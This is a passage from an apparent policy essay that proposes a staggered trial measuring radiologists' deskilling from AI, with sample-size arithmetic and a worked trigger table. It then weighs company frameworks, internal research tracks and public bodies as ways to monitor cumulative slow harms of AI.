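2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² ÷ 4² = 98

Doctors at the same hospital tend to resemble one another, so ten from one hospital provide less information than ten from different ones. A typical allowance for this raises the number needed in each group to 142. If a fifth drop out, as in Zhao and colleagues' trial, each group needs to start with 178. Recruiting ten doctors from each of the 36 hospitals would provide 360, or 180 per group.

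The body acts if the hospitals with AI score at least 3 points below those without it in two tests in a row. With this many doctors, chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about 2% of tests.

| Month | Average score, hospitals with AI | Average score, waiting hospitals | Gap | Growth in gap since last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 80 | 80 | 0 | – |
| **6** | 80 | 81 | 1 | 1 |
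| **12** | 79 | 81 | 2 | 1 |
| **18** | 79 | 82 | 3 | 1 |
| **24** | 78 | 82 | 4 | 1 |

In this example, the trigger is met at month 24. Without the waiting hospitals, the body would see a fall of only 2 points, because practice at the test raises everyone's scores and hides half of the loss. If it compared each test only with the previous one, it would never see the gap grow by more than a point.

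The body then requires hospitals with AI to set aside an hour a week for unaided reading. Half of them, chosen at random, start at once, and the others start three months later. If scores recover in the first group, the loss was mostly from lack of practice. If they don't, the body requires that the software hide its markings until the doctor has recorded a first opinion.

At two hours each, the tests would take about 3,600 hours, or roughly two years of one doctor's working time. Making the other hospitals wait for the software is harder to justify than spending that time. If the software turned out to find many more cancers, they should get it early, even though that would end the comparison.

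The design could still miss a decline in vigilance, because doctors may concentrate harder in a test than on an ordinary afternoon. It also does not cover trainees who have never worked without the software, so they would need a separate study.

### Would this take effort from urgent tests?

The radiologists' study would compete with other medical research, but hardly at all with tests for biological weapons. Competition is more serious inside AI companies, where urgent tests and research on slow harms may need the same engineers, although some software might serve both.

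Li and colleagues answer the objection about cost by proposing to match the amount of evidence required to a product's purpose. A tool that does one isolated task would need much less study than a companion that remembers its users for years. Companies could also try easily reversible safeguards while waiting for better evidence. This seems a fair answer to the worry that long studies would delay every release, but it doesn't settle who should pay for a harm that many models contribute to.

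### Three ways to divide the work

Kasirzadeh (2024) made a similar point about responsibility before most companies had published a framework, warning in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* that several models could each stay below a threshold for catastrophe and together exceed it. Kasirzadeh suggests revising the frameworks, adding others alongside them, and making them part of regulation. These suggestions correspond roughly to three ways of dividing the work on slow harms.

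| | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Widen the frameworks** | A bad result could stop a release | Vague thresholds could weaken the existing rules, and each company sees only its own models |
| **Create a separate track inside each company** | Specialists can study users for years without holding up weapons tests | Managers can ignore the findings, and companies still can't see the total |
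| **Have a public body assess the total** | It can study people who use several companies' products | It needs data from companies and legal power to act |

Widening the frameworks suits manipulation, which developers can partly test before release, better than deskilling, which depends largely on how people use a model.

Anthropic already has a separate track, its research on society and the economy. To have much effect, such a team would need the right to publish its findings and a promise that certain results would at least delay a release or change a product. Outside evaluators wouldn't necessarily be more independent. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies have often chosen and paid their own assessors, and could sometimes block the publication of bad results. The Code offers some protection by requiring companies to give outside evaluators free access to their models for monitoring,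 unless a model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. Companies normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days.

Only the third arrangement deals directly with total harm, because a public body can act without first deciding which company's chatbot did the damage. It could divide the cost of surveying users among companies according to how much people use their products. This division would be rough, and a company's share of the cost wouldn't imply that it had caused the same share of the harm.

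Several public bodies do part of this work. The UK AI Security Institute has helped run trials lasting several weeks. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN-established Independent International Scientific Panel on AI includes the erosion of shared reality among its main findings. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* has a section on monitoring the whole AI "ecosystem". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* brings together evidence on many risks but makes no specific policy recommendations. It covers skill loss and describes the evidence on the psychological effects of companion apps as early-stage, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

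Reviews like these could show a regulator where to look, but someone still has to collect the same measurements year after year. The first round is the most urgent because it supplies the baseline. A body founded in 2030 could ask companies for their old records, but it couldn't go back and test how well radiologists read scans without AI in 2026.
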